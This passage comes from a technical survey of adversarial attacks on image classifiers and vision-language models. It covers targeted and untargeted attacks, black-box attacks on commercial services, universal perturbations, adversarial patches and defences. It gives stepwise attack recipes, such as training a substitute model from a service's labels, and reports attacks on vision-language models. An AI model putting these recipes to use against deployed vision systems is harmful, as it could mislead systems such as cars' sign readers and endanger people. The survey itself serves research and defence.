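where Z stands for the logits. The function g is a margin loss. It measures how far the target's logit trails the strongest rival, and it falls to zero once the target draws level. In the three-label example with target C, g is 1 at the start and still 0.6 at (−0.5, 0.5), because B is ahead there. It reaches zero at (−0.2, 0.8).

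Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven loss functions. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost evenly, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial one. A loss built on that probability needs a huge c to start the search, and the same c then drives the search towards the target regardless of the perturbation's size. The margin loss avoids this problem because it uses logits.

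Here c multiplies the loss, so a small c favours a small perturbation. In the example, with c = 1 the attack stops at (−0.2, 0.5), where C has 0.5 and its rivals have 0.8. The smallest c that brings C level with them is 1.6. For a network, nobody can work out this value in advance, so the attack runs a binary search, trying a larger c after a failure and a smaller one after a success, and keeps the smallest perturbation found. It keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by setting each one to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w.

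Carlini and Wagner reported three figures for each dataset. The best case tries the wrong labels and keeps the easiest, the average case picks a wrong label at random, and the worst case keeps the hardest. Their attack reached the target every time, with these average sizes:

| Dataset | Labels | Norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
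| CIFAR-10 | 10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | 10 | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In L2, the hardest target (the worst case) requires a change about twice as large as the easiest (the best case) on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. In L0, the ImageNet ratio is over 100. This pattern is consistent with the gap growing with the number of labels, although the datasets also differ in their images and networks. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already gets wrong needs no change in the best case, which lowers that average and raises the ratio. It is unclear exactly what the ImageNet ratios compare, because the paper describes the best and worst cases as estimates from 100 randomly chosen targets,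 but its results table labels those columns "untargeted" and "least likely".

Weaker attacks were much less successful at producing a chosen label than at causing any error. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method always caused an untargeted error, but it produced a randomly chosen label for only 2% of images and the least likely label for none. The iterative version produced the random label for 99% of images and the least likely label for 98%. For untargeted errors on ImageNet, DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.91, almost three times the 0.32 of the new attack, so its perturbations were much larger than necessary.

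The paper overstates its results when it claims that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet photograph any desired label. That flip changes a pixel by one step on the 0–255 scale, or 0.004, which matches the average L∞ size of the change needed for the easiest label. The changes needed for other labels were larger, though still tiny: 0.006 for a random target, or about one and a half steps, and 0.01 for the least likely label, or about two and a half.

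### Attacks without the weights

All of these methods need gradients, and someone who attacks a commercial service has none. One way round this is to train a substitute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did it with nothing but the labels the service returned:

1. Collect a few representative images, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
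2. Submit them to the service and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
4. Alter each image slightly in a direction that changes the substitute's score for its label, and add the altered copy to the collection.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a few rounds, then attack the substitute and submit the results to the service.

Step 4 concentrates the queries where the substitute's output is changing, which is where matching the target matters most. When the researchers submitted random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds.

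A network hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84% of the resulting images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96% and 89%. Any wrong label counted as a success. The researchers had created these models in their own accounts, so they knew the data, but the attack did not use that knowledge.

The other way is to attack the target directly and estimate its gradient from queries. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can submit two copies of an image that differ slightly in one pixel value and compare the losses. Estimating the complete gradient this way takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph. *ZOO* (2017) reduced the number of queries by updating a few values at a time, starting with the most important, and by searching for a coarser perturbation with fewer values to estimate. Its results came close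 to those of the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data.

In a query attack, the attacker works on the real target throughout and can pursue a chosen label as directly as in a white-box attack. An attacker who uses a substitute model depends on the perturbation transferring to the target.

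### Errors transfer, chosen labels mostly don't

Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, 2016) tested whether targeted adversarial examples transfer between five ImageNet networks. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, gave each a target label far from its real content, and made adversarial examples on one network at a time. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

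Untargeted examples made on one network caused the other networks to misclassify 61% to 95% of images. Targeted examples always worked on the network they were made for, but the other networks gave the target label for only 0% to 4% of images, and larger perturbations didn't raise that rate.

Targeted attacks did transfer to another network when they were made against several networks at once. The researchers averaged the probabilities of four networks, attacked the average, and tested the results on a fifth. The fifth network gave the target label for between 11% and 46% of images, depending on which network they had left out. These perturbations were larger than the earlier ones, at about 30. Untargeted attacks made the same way needed perturbations of about 17, and the left-out network mislabelled at least 94% of the images.

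To see why, they mapped the labels that each network gave to images on a plane through one photograph. The region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks, but further out the networks disagreed about which wrong label applied. A perturbation that moves the image out of one network's correct region therefore tends to move it out of the others' too, but the networks may then give it different wrong labels. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on this plane, which also helps explain why a single gradient step so rarely produces the target label. One photograph is weak evidence for a general explanation, though the transfer results are consistent with it.

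The same study also found that the input gradients of these ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles to each other for most images, so the networks don't simply share the direction in which the loss increases fastest. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that errors transfer because networks learn similar weights.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and label list they didn't know. Most of the targeted examples that misled Clarifai did so without producing a label close to the target. Of those made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 18% received one close to the target. For those made on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

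Untargeted transfer has since improved a good deal. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on one network, ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested them on others:

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Repeated steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
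| Repeated steps, with gradients from earlier steps and nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA, a later method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Attacks that take repeated steps work better than single-step attacks on ResNet-50 but worse on other networks, apparently because they fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained networks lower the accuracy of other networks more than examples made on ordinary ones. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an attacker free to choose a defended substitute reduced the target's accuracy 3.7 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times as much on ImageNet. Both results count errors of any kind.

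Targeted attacks have improved less than untargeted ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) runs its main untargeted tests at a perturbation budget of 4/255 but recommends 16/255 for targeted tests, because most attacks have a targeted success rate of nearly 0% at 4/255. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones. At small budgets, the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates that Liu's team found in 2016 is still almost as wide as it can be.

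Part of the gap comes from how researchers count successes. A large perturbation can spoil an image enough to cause errors in any network, and some images were mislabelled to begin with. Both can inflate an untargeted success rate, but neither is likely to produce one particular label out of 1,000. When Liu's team added random noise to their photographs, no network gave the target label. Targeted transfer is therefore clearer evidence that two networks share a weakness.

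Models that take an image and answer in text have no fixed list of labels, so someone has to decide whether an answer is close enough to the target, as Liu's team did with Clarifai's unfamiliar labels. An answer that merely mentions the target object may count as a success, which is easier to achieve than one exact label. A high targeted success rate on such a model therefore isn't directly comparable with the near-zero rates on classifiers.

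### Which goal suits which question

Robust accuracy counts every wrong label as a failure, so evaluators should estimate it with untargeted attacks. Using only random targets could badly overstate a network's robustness. When Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, it produced a randomly chosen target label for 51% of images and some wrong label for 99%. Trying every wrong label as a target is slower than a single untargeted attack but often finds smaller perturbations, and it is practical with ten labels.

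A targeted attack is the right test when the harm depends on a specific output. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that a car's classifier reads as a yield sign. An untargeted error rate could overstate this danger, since it also counts errors that would leave the car stationary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar point with Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An attack can easily make a classifier confuse the two breeds, but the error has little effect. A random target is also the wrong test, because the easiest and hardest targets can differ in difficulty by a factor of seven. The evaluator has to test the outputs that would do harm, and if there are several, the attacker needs only the easiest of them.

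## One perturbation for most images, from 2016

Until 2016, attackers computed a separate perturbation for each image they wanted a network to mislabel. That year, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single faint pattern that changed an ImageNet network's label for most of the 50,000 photographs they added it to. They had used none of these photographs to compute the pattern. An attacker who has such a pattern doesn't need to see an image in advance or compute a new perturbation for it.

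They called the pattern a universal perturbation and defined it by two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here v is the perturbation, ξ is its maximum size in the chosen norm, μ is the distribution of natural images, and k̂(x) is the label the network gives to x. Elsewhere δ stands for a perturbation, but here it is the share of images that may keep their label. With δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate.

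### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set of sample images, and goes through them in turn:

1. Add the current v to the next image. If the label has already changed, move on to the following image.
2. If it hasn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, and add this change to v.
3. If v is now over the budget, project it back. For an L2 budget this means shrinking the whole of v.
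4. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on the sample images. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

Suppose each image has two pixel values and the L2 budget is 1.5. Image A changes label once the perturbation v raises the first value by 1, image B once v raises the second value by 1, and image C once v raises the second value by 0.2 more than the first. Visiting A makes v = (1, 0), and visiting B makes it (1, 1). For C, the smallest extra change is (−0.1, 0.1), which gives v = (0.9, 1.1). That changes C's label but returns A to its original label, so the algorithm may need several passes. A tighter budget can also undo earlier label changes. With a budget of 1.2, the projection would shrink (1, 1) to (0.85, 0.85), which is too small to change the label of A or B.

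The algorithm searches for any perturbation within the budget, not necessarily the smallest. The result depends on the order of the images. Five runs on GoogLeNet with different orders produced five perturbations that look alike but are nearly orthogonal as vectors.

### Unseen images and other networks

For the main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the fooling rates on the 50,000 unseen images. Each row is one perturbation, and each column is the network that received it:

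| Made for | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 45.5% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 84.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 56.5% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 53.6% | 58.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 47.7% | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
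| VGG-F | 48.4% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

Each perturbation changed the label on between 78% and 94% of unseen images when tested on the network it was made for. These rates are within two percentage points of those on the 10,000 images used to make the perturbations, so the perturbations hardly overfit. A perturbation made for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, or one for every two classes, still changed the label on more than 30% of unseen images.

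Transfer between networks is weaker but substantial. It works best between similar ones, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and the fooling rate is at least 39% for every pair. All of these results are untargeted, and some labels would change under any disturbance of this size.

Most of the misclassified images receive one of a few "dominant" labels, although nothing in the algorithm favours any label. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from label *i* to label *j* whenever most perturbed images of class *i* were classified as *j*. The graph had separate clusters, and in each one most arrows led to the same label. The researchers guessed that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which makes them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

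### Shared directions

The universal perturbations had an L2 norm of 2,000 when their size was limited in that norm. This is about 40 times the norm of a typical perturbation tailored to a single image, and about a tenth of what random noise needs to change the label of most ImageNet photographs. The researchers estimate that the noise needs a norm of about 20,000. Noise has to be larger than a tailored perturbation by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of pixel values, so a typical tailored perturbation has a norm of about 50.

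At that norm of 2,000, random noise changed CaffeNet's label on 10% of images, and the universal perturbation changed it on 85%. The boundaries near different photographs must therefore face in related directions, because otherwise no single perturbation could do much better than noise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, for each of many images, the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. This perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near that image. They scaled these vectors to the same length, put them in the columns of a matrix, and calculated its singular values, which measure how much the vectors lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the vectors were parallel, one singular value would be large and the rest zero. If their directions were random, the singular values would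 fall slowly. The singular values for CaffeNet fell quickly, so the boundaries near different photographs mostly face in a limited number of shared directions.

They then picked a random vector, again with a norm of 2,000, from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions. It changed the label on 38% of new images. Shared directions clearly help, but 38% is well below 85%. The researchers attributed the gap to the algorithm, which picks a good direction within this space rather than a random one.

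A year later, most of the same team offered a different explanation in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). They proved that if boundaries are flat and their perpendiculars lie in a space of m dimensions, there is a perturbation v, with a size proportional to √m, such that for most images x, either x + v or x − v gets a new label. This is weaker than universality. If a classifier has two labels and a flat boundary, a perturbation that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other away from it, and so fools half the images at most. For deep networks, m is also rather large, and so is the guaranteed perturbation.

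When a decision boundary curves around an image, a perturbation can cross it with either sign. Suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If the boundary is flat, moving the image parallel to it never crosses it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 that curves around the image, a sideways move in either direction reaches it after a distance of √(5² − 4²) = 3. When the boundaries near most images curve around them along the same direction, a moderate step in that direction changes most labels.

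The 2017 analysis tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers used 100 images to compute the directions in which the boundary curved most on average, then drew random vectors from the space of those directions. These vectors changed the label on nearly 85% of unseen images at a fifth of the size that random noise would need. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well, and random vectors from the space of perpendiculars did not reach this rate. The boundary is almost flat in most directions, but LeNet shared some of its strongly curved directions with a second network, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

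The full test covered only one small network, though the researchers also plotted cross-sections of the boundaries of two ImageNet networks and found the same curvature. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) likewise found that different images largely share the curved directions, and points out that universal perturbations follow from this shared geometry. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that a small perturbation can change an image's classification whenever the boundary is near, whatever the boundary's shape. Curvature and vulnerability occur together in neural networks, but they need not in other classifiers.

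This account appears to conflict with that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too close to linear. Both can be true, because a decision boundary may be flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. But the curved directions seem to matter most for universal perturbations.

### The perturbation as a picture of something

In the geometric account, the perturbation moves an image across a decision boundary. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) proposes instead that the network responds to the perturbation as an object in its own right, and hardly to the photograph.

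In their test, they give the network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, and record all 1,000 logits each time. Then they calculate how strongly the logits for the sum correlate with those for each part. They first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these the label matched the photograph with the higher correlation.

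When moderate random noise is added to an image, the logits for the sum stay close to those for the image alone, with a correlation of 0.91. When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" is added instead, the correlation with the image's logits falls to nearly zero and the correlation with the perturbation's logits is high. For a perturbation tailored to one image, the pattern reverses. The network responds to a tailored perturbation on its own as it would to noise, and the perturbation works only when combined with the image it was made for.

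This would also account for the dominant labels, because a network that recognises the pattern as something in particular should give many different photographs the same label. The evidence is weaker for untargeted universal perturbations, the kind for which the dominant labels were found. In those cases the perturbation still outweighs the image, but by less. The main analysis also rests on one network and one photograph, with further cases in a supplement. The correlations don't explain why a network should respond so strongly to such a faint pattern, and a theory based on curvature may still be needed to explain that.

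### Less data, faster methods, chosen victims

The original algorithm processes images one at a time and needs thousands of them. Later methods differ mainly in what they are designed to disturb and which images they require.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignore the labels and attack an early layer of the network. A small perturbation v changes the output of layer i by roughly Jᵢ(x)v, where Jᵢ(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. They look for the v that makes this change largest over a batch of images:

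$$\max_v\ \sum_{j} \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|_\infty = 10$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, which a simple iteration finds without storing these enormous matrices. A perturbation computed from 64 images changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, and one computed from 16 images changed 56%. Early layers gave the best results. The patterns resemble the edges and textures that these layers detect, so the perturbation may work by filling the image with false edges.

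Other researchers train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into universal perturbations. One such method, NAG, trains the generator to lower the target network's confidence in its original labels and to produce perturbations that differ from one another. Its perturbations changed GoogLeNet's label for 90% of images, compared with 79% for the original algorithm.

Data-free methods use no real images. Fast Feature Fool, the earliest, searches for a perturbation that makes the units in every layer respond as strongly as possible. A later method makes artificial images to represent each class, by changing noise until the network assigns it a label with high confidence, and then trains a generator on them. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, calculate a perturbation for each class from the network's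 weights, with no search, and report fooling rates of 34% to 51% on ImageNet.

In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) collected white-box fooling rates on ImageNet:

| Method | Images needed | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | Training images | 78.9% | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Generator (NAG) | Training images | 90.4% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
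| Direct gradient steps on v | Training images | 88.9% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 56.4% | 47.1% | – |
| Generator with artificial stand-ins | None | 75.3% | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| Direct gradient steps on v | Artificial jigsaw patterns | 87.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% |

The simplest approach does well. It trains v like network weights, using gradient steps on batches of images, without a generator or DeepFool. The survey's lead researchers invented the versions in the table, so they are not neutral judges, but the margins on VGG-16 are large.

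Gradient steps also make it easy to choose a target label. Zhang and his co-authors reasoned in 2020 that any photographs should do for the computation, since the photograph acts as background noise. They made targeted universal perturbations from an unrelated collection of images and report results comparable to methods that use the original training data. However, a single perturbation can only push all images towards the same label. The targeted success rate was mostly low on other networks, as it is for tailored perturbations, and was higher only within the same family of architectures. A person can make out shapes that look like sea lions in the perturbations aimed at "sea lion".

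A system that suddenly gets everything wrong attracts attention, so the same group made perturbations that fool a network only on chosen classes (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020, in *CD-UAP*). Computing the perturbation from those classes alone also harmed the others. When they used only five of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on these five fell from 65% to 2%, but accuracy on the other 95 also fell, from 70% to 17%. With a separate loss that protects the remaining classes, an attack on five classes of CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on them from 91% to 9%, while accuracy on the other five fell from 92% to 82%, a drop that could still reveal the attack.

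### The adversarial patch

All of these perturbations cover the whole image, which makes them hard to use on a camera's view of a real scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed the change to be visible. Their attack replaces a small part of the image with a brightly coloured sticker. Like a universal perturbation, the sticker works on images it was not made for, but it also makes the network output a label the attacker chose.

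They optimise the patch p over random images x, positions l, and rotations and sizes s:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,s}\Big[\log P\big(t \mid A(p,x,l,s)\big)\Big]$$

The function A pastes the patch into the image, and P is the probability the network gives to the target label t. The average runs over many images and positions, so the patch can't depend on any particular background or place in the picture.

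Brown and colleagues trained patches for the label "toaster" on five ImageNet networks, and also trained patches on four of them and tested on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was far less effective than patches of comparable size. They suggest that the patches work because of how people set up classification tasks. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to identify the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. This explanation fits the idea that universal perturbations act as features. It also led Brown and colleagues to expect that a system that labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster and still get the rest of the scene right.

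For the printed test, they photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG-16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the printed patch, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This result comes from one scene, and they had trained the patch on VGG-16. The patch also worked to some extent against a phone app they had not trained it on, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

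### CLIP and vision-language models

Many image systems since 2021 have no fixed list of labels and build on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has two networks, called encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, the user writes out the possible labels and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, often take their image encoder from CLIP, so a weakness in the encoder may affect every model that uses it.

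Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one perturbation that works across many of these models. Because there is no label to change, they choose v to make the vector of x + v as dissimilar as possible to the vector of x. At each step, the method picks a few encoders from a pool of up to 64 public ones, favouring those that v currently fools least, and improves v against them. The L∞ budget is 12/255.

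They tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool. They define the success rate as the share of the original accuracy that is lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. These rates aren't comparable with fooling rates. The perturbation made from 64 encoders averaged 75.6% over eight sets of images, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet, the perturbation scored 63.4%.

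Variety among the encoders seems to be the main reason. A perturbation made from one encoder scored 48.4%. Choosing at random from a pool of 16 raised this to 66.9%, and favouring the encoders that were hardest to fool raised it only to 69.2%. Judging by Huang and colleagues' own figures, this selection rule seems to add little beyond the larger pool, though they credit it for much of the method's success.

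The same perturbation also harmed four vision-language models that the attack had not used. The table gives the share of the original score lost:

| Model | Captions (MSCOCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The losses are uneven, and MiniGPT-4's performance barely dropped on one set of questions. These are open models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform. To a person, the patterns look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, but the encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese.

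A lower score shows only that the model's answers got worse. An attacker may want a particular answer, and *X-Transfer* includes a version that pulls the image's vector towards a chosen text. *VisInject* (2026) scores disruption and injection separately, using 6,615 pairs of responses from vision-language models. Its title states that disruption is not injection, repeating for these models the lesson that untargeted success does not predict targeted success.

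Researchers have also extended universal attacks to models that take both images and text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a universal image perturbation with a universal text change, which swaps a word for a fixed replacement. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that nobody had yet evaluated universal attacks on vision-language models that drive cars, although an attacker who puts a patch by the road can't know which model the next car uses.

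### Defences against universal perturbations

In principle, universal perturbations should be easier to defend against than perturbations tailored to each image. A network that resists every perturbation up to a given size also resists the universal ones, but a network that resists universal perturbations may still fail against tailored ones.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make VGG-F more robust by retraining it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations, added one of them at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. They then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round gave 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement on 76.2%. Their 2017 analysis suggests that this is because the space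 of curved directions contains many universal perturbations, so a network trained to resist ten of them is still vulnerable to the others.

The alternative is to compute new universal perturbations throughout training, which is slow because a good one takes many steps. According to the 2021 survey, one method of this kind needs 20 times the computation of normal training. A faster version updates the perturbation and the network's weights in the same step. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) keeps a separate perturbation for each class, so the network learns from more varied perturbations. These would be useless to an attacker, who would have to know an image's class before choosing one, but the defender knows the class of every training image. The survey, by the same group, reports a large gain in robustness that is also more even across classes.

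Another approach cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the perturbation, and uses what was removed to detect whether the image had been attacked. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) instead repairs the features inside the network, and claims that training on one type of universal attack protects against several others. These defences are reassuring only if they still work against an attacker who knows about them and computes the perturbation through the classifier and the repair step together. According to the survey, as of 2021 only adversarial training had withstood strong white-box attacks.

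Patches need their own defences, because training against small changes to every pixel doesn't protect a network against a large change to a few. *PatchCleanser* (2021) is one such defence, which comes with a proof and works with any image classifier. In recent tests on vision-language models, attacks have mostly succeeded despite defences. *LAMP* (2026), a universal attack on models that compare several images at once, succeeded 70% and 69% of the time against two existing defences. An earlier attack succeeded 56% of the time against the first of them.

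## Rival explanations of why small changes work, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have proposed explanations for adversarial examples other than linear behaviour and tilted boundaries. These include the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of training data, patterns in the images themselves, and the way networks store what they learn.

### Rare errors that lie close to everything

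Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced photographs with a problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

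They next searched for errors with projected gradient descent, putting the point back on its own sphere after every step. A point that stays at radius 1 still belongs to the inner class, so any change of label is an error. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier which gets a small share of the sphere wrong has this problem. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

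$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. A cap covering 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.10. Nearly all other points lie close to the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from the cap.

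Reducing the error rate raises this limit only slowly. With one error in 10 million the limit is 0.23, little more than twice the limit with one error in 100. The researchers trained 60 networks on different amounts of data, and wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. They concluded that on this dataset a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

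The geometry doesn't force a classifier to make any errors, though. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust method for the same two spheres. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and random points on the outer one are about 1.84 apart. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one group and the outer points stay isolated. Moving a new point slightly doesn't change whether it links to the inner group.

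### When are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images, treated as points in a cube where every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. They used concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies a short distance from any set that fills half the space. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an image with a different label within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

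$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a U of 1. At ε = 10, the distance Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on photographs, the fraction that multiplies U is about 10⁻²⁷⁵. The probability is therefore practically 1 unless U is extremely large.

U is very large for photographs. Even if a class of 224 by 224 images were spread evenly over a region in which each of the 150,528 values could take 99% of its range, U would be (1/0.99) to the power 150,528, or about 10⁶⁵⁷, and the theorem would guarantee nothing at this distance. Real photographs occupy a far smaller region, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, which makes U larger still. For the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U is 1, although Shafahi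 and colleagues have a tighter version for classes that take up very little of the cube.

The theorem also counts every nearby image with a different label, even if the image really shows something else. The researchers who proved it argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions, and they describe an image class whose robustness has no fundamental link to dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

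Photographs also lack the simple link between test error and robustness that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres. Adversarial training usually makes a network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. A limit on the distance to the nearest error can hold for both this network and an ordinarily trained one, but something other than the error rate must explain why one is more robust.

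### Too few examples

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. They studied two classes that form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. According to Salvatore and colleagues' summary, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least in proportion to √d, whatever the learning method.

A calculation with one simple learner shows what the extra data does. Suppose each example has d = 10,000 coordinates. Every coordinate of the first class's centre is 1 or −1, the second class's centre is the negative of the first, and each coordinate of an example has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner flips the signs of the second class's examples, averages all the examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

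| | 1 example | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score of a new input (positive is correct) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2,600 | 710 |
| Average size of a weight | 4.1 | 1.17 |
| Fall in score if an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.25 | 10,200 | 2,900 |

Training on one example gives an accuracy above 99.9%. But most of each weight is noise from that example, and an attacker can exploit the noise as easily as the signal, so the attack succeeds on about half of all inputs. With 25 examples, the noise mostly averages out and the attack almost never works.

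The spheres provide an experimental case. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic" network, which squares its hidden values and so always has an ellipsoid as its boundary:

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 = 1$$

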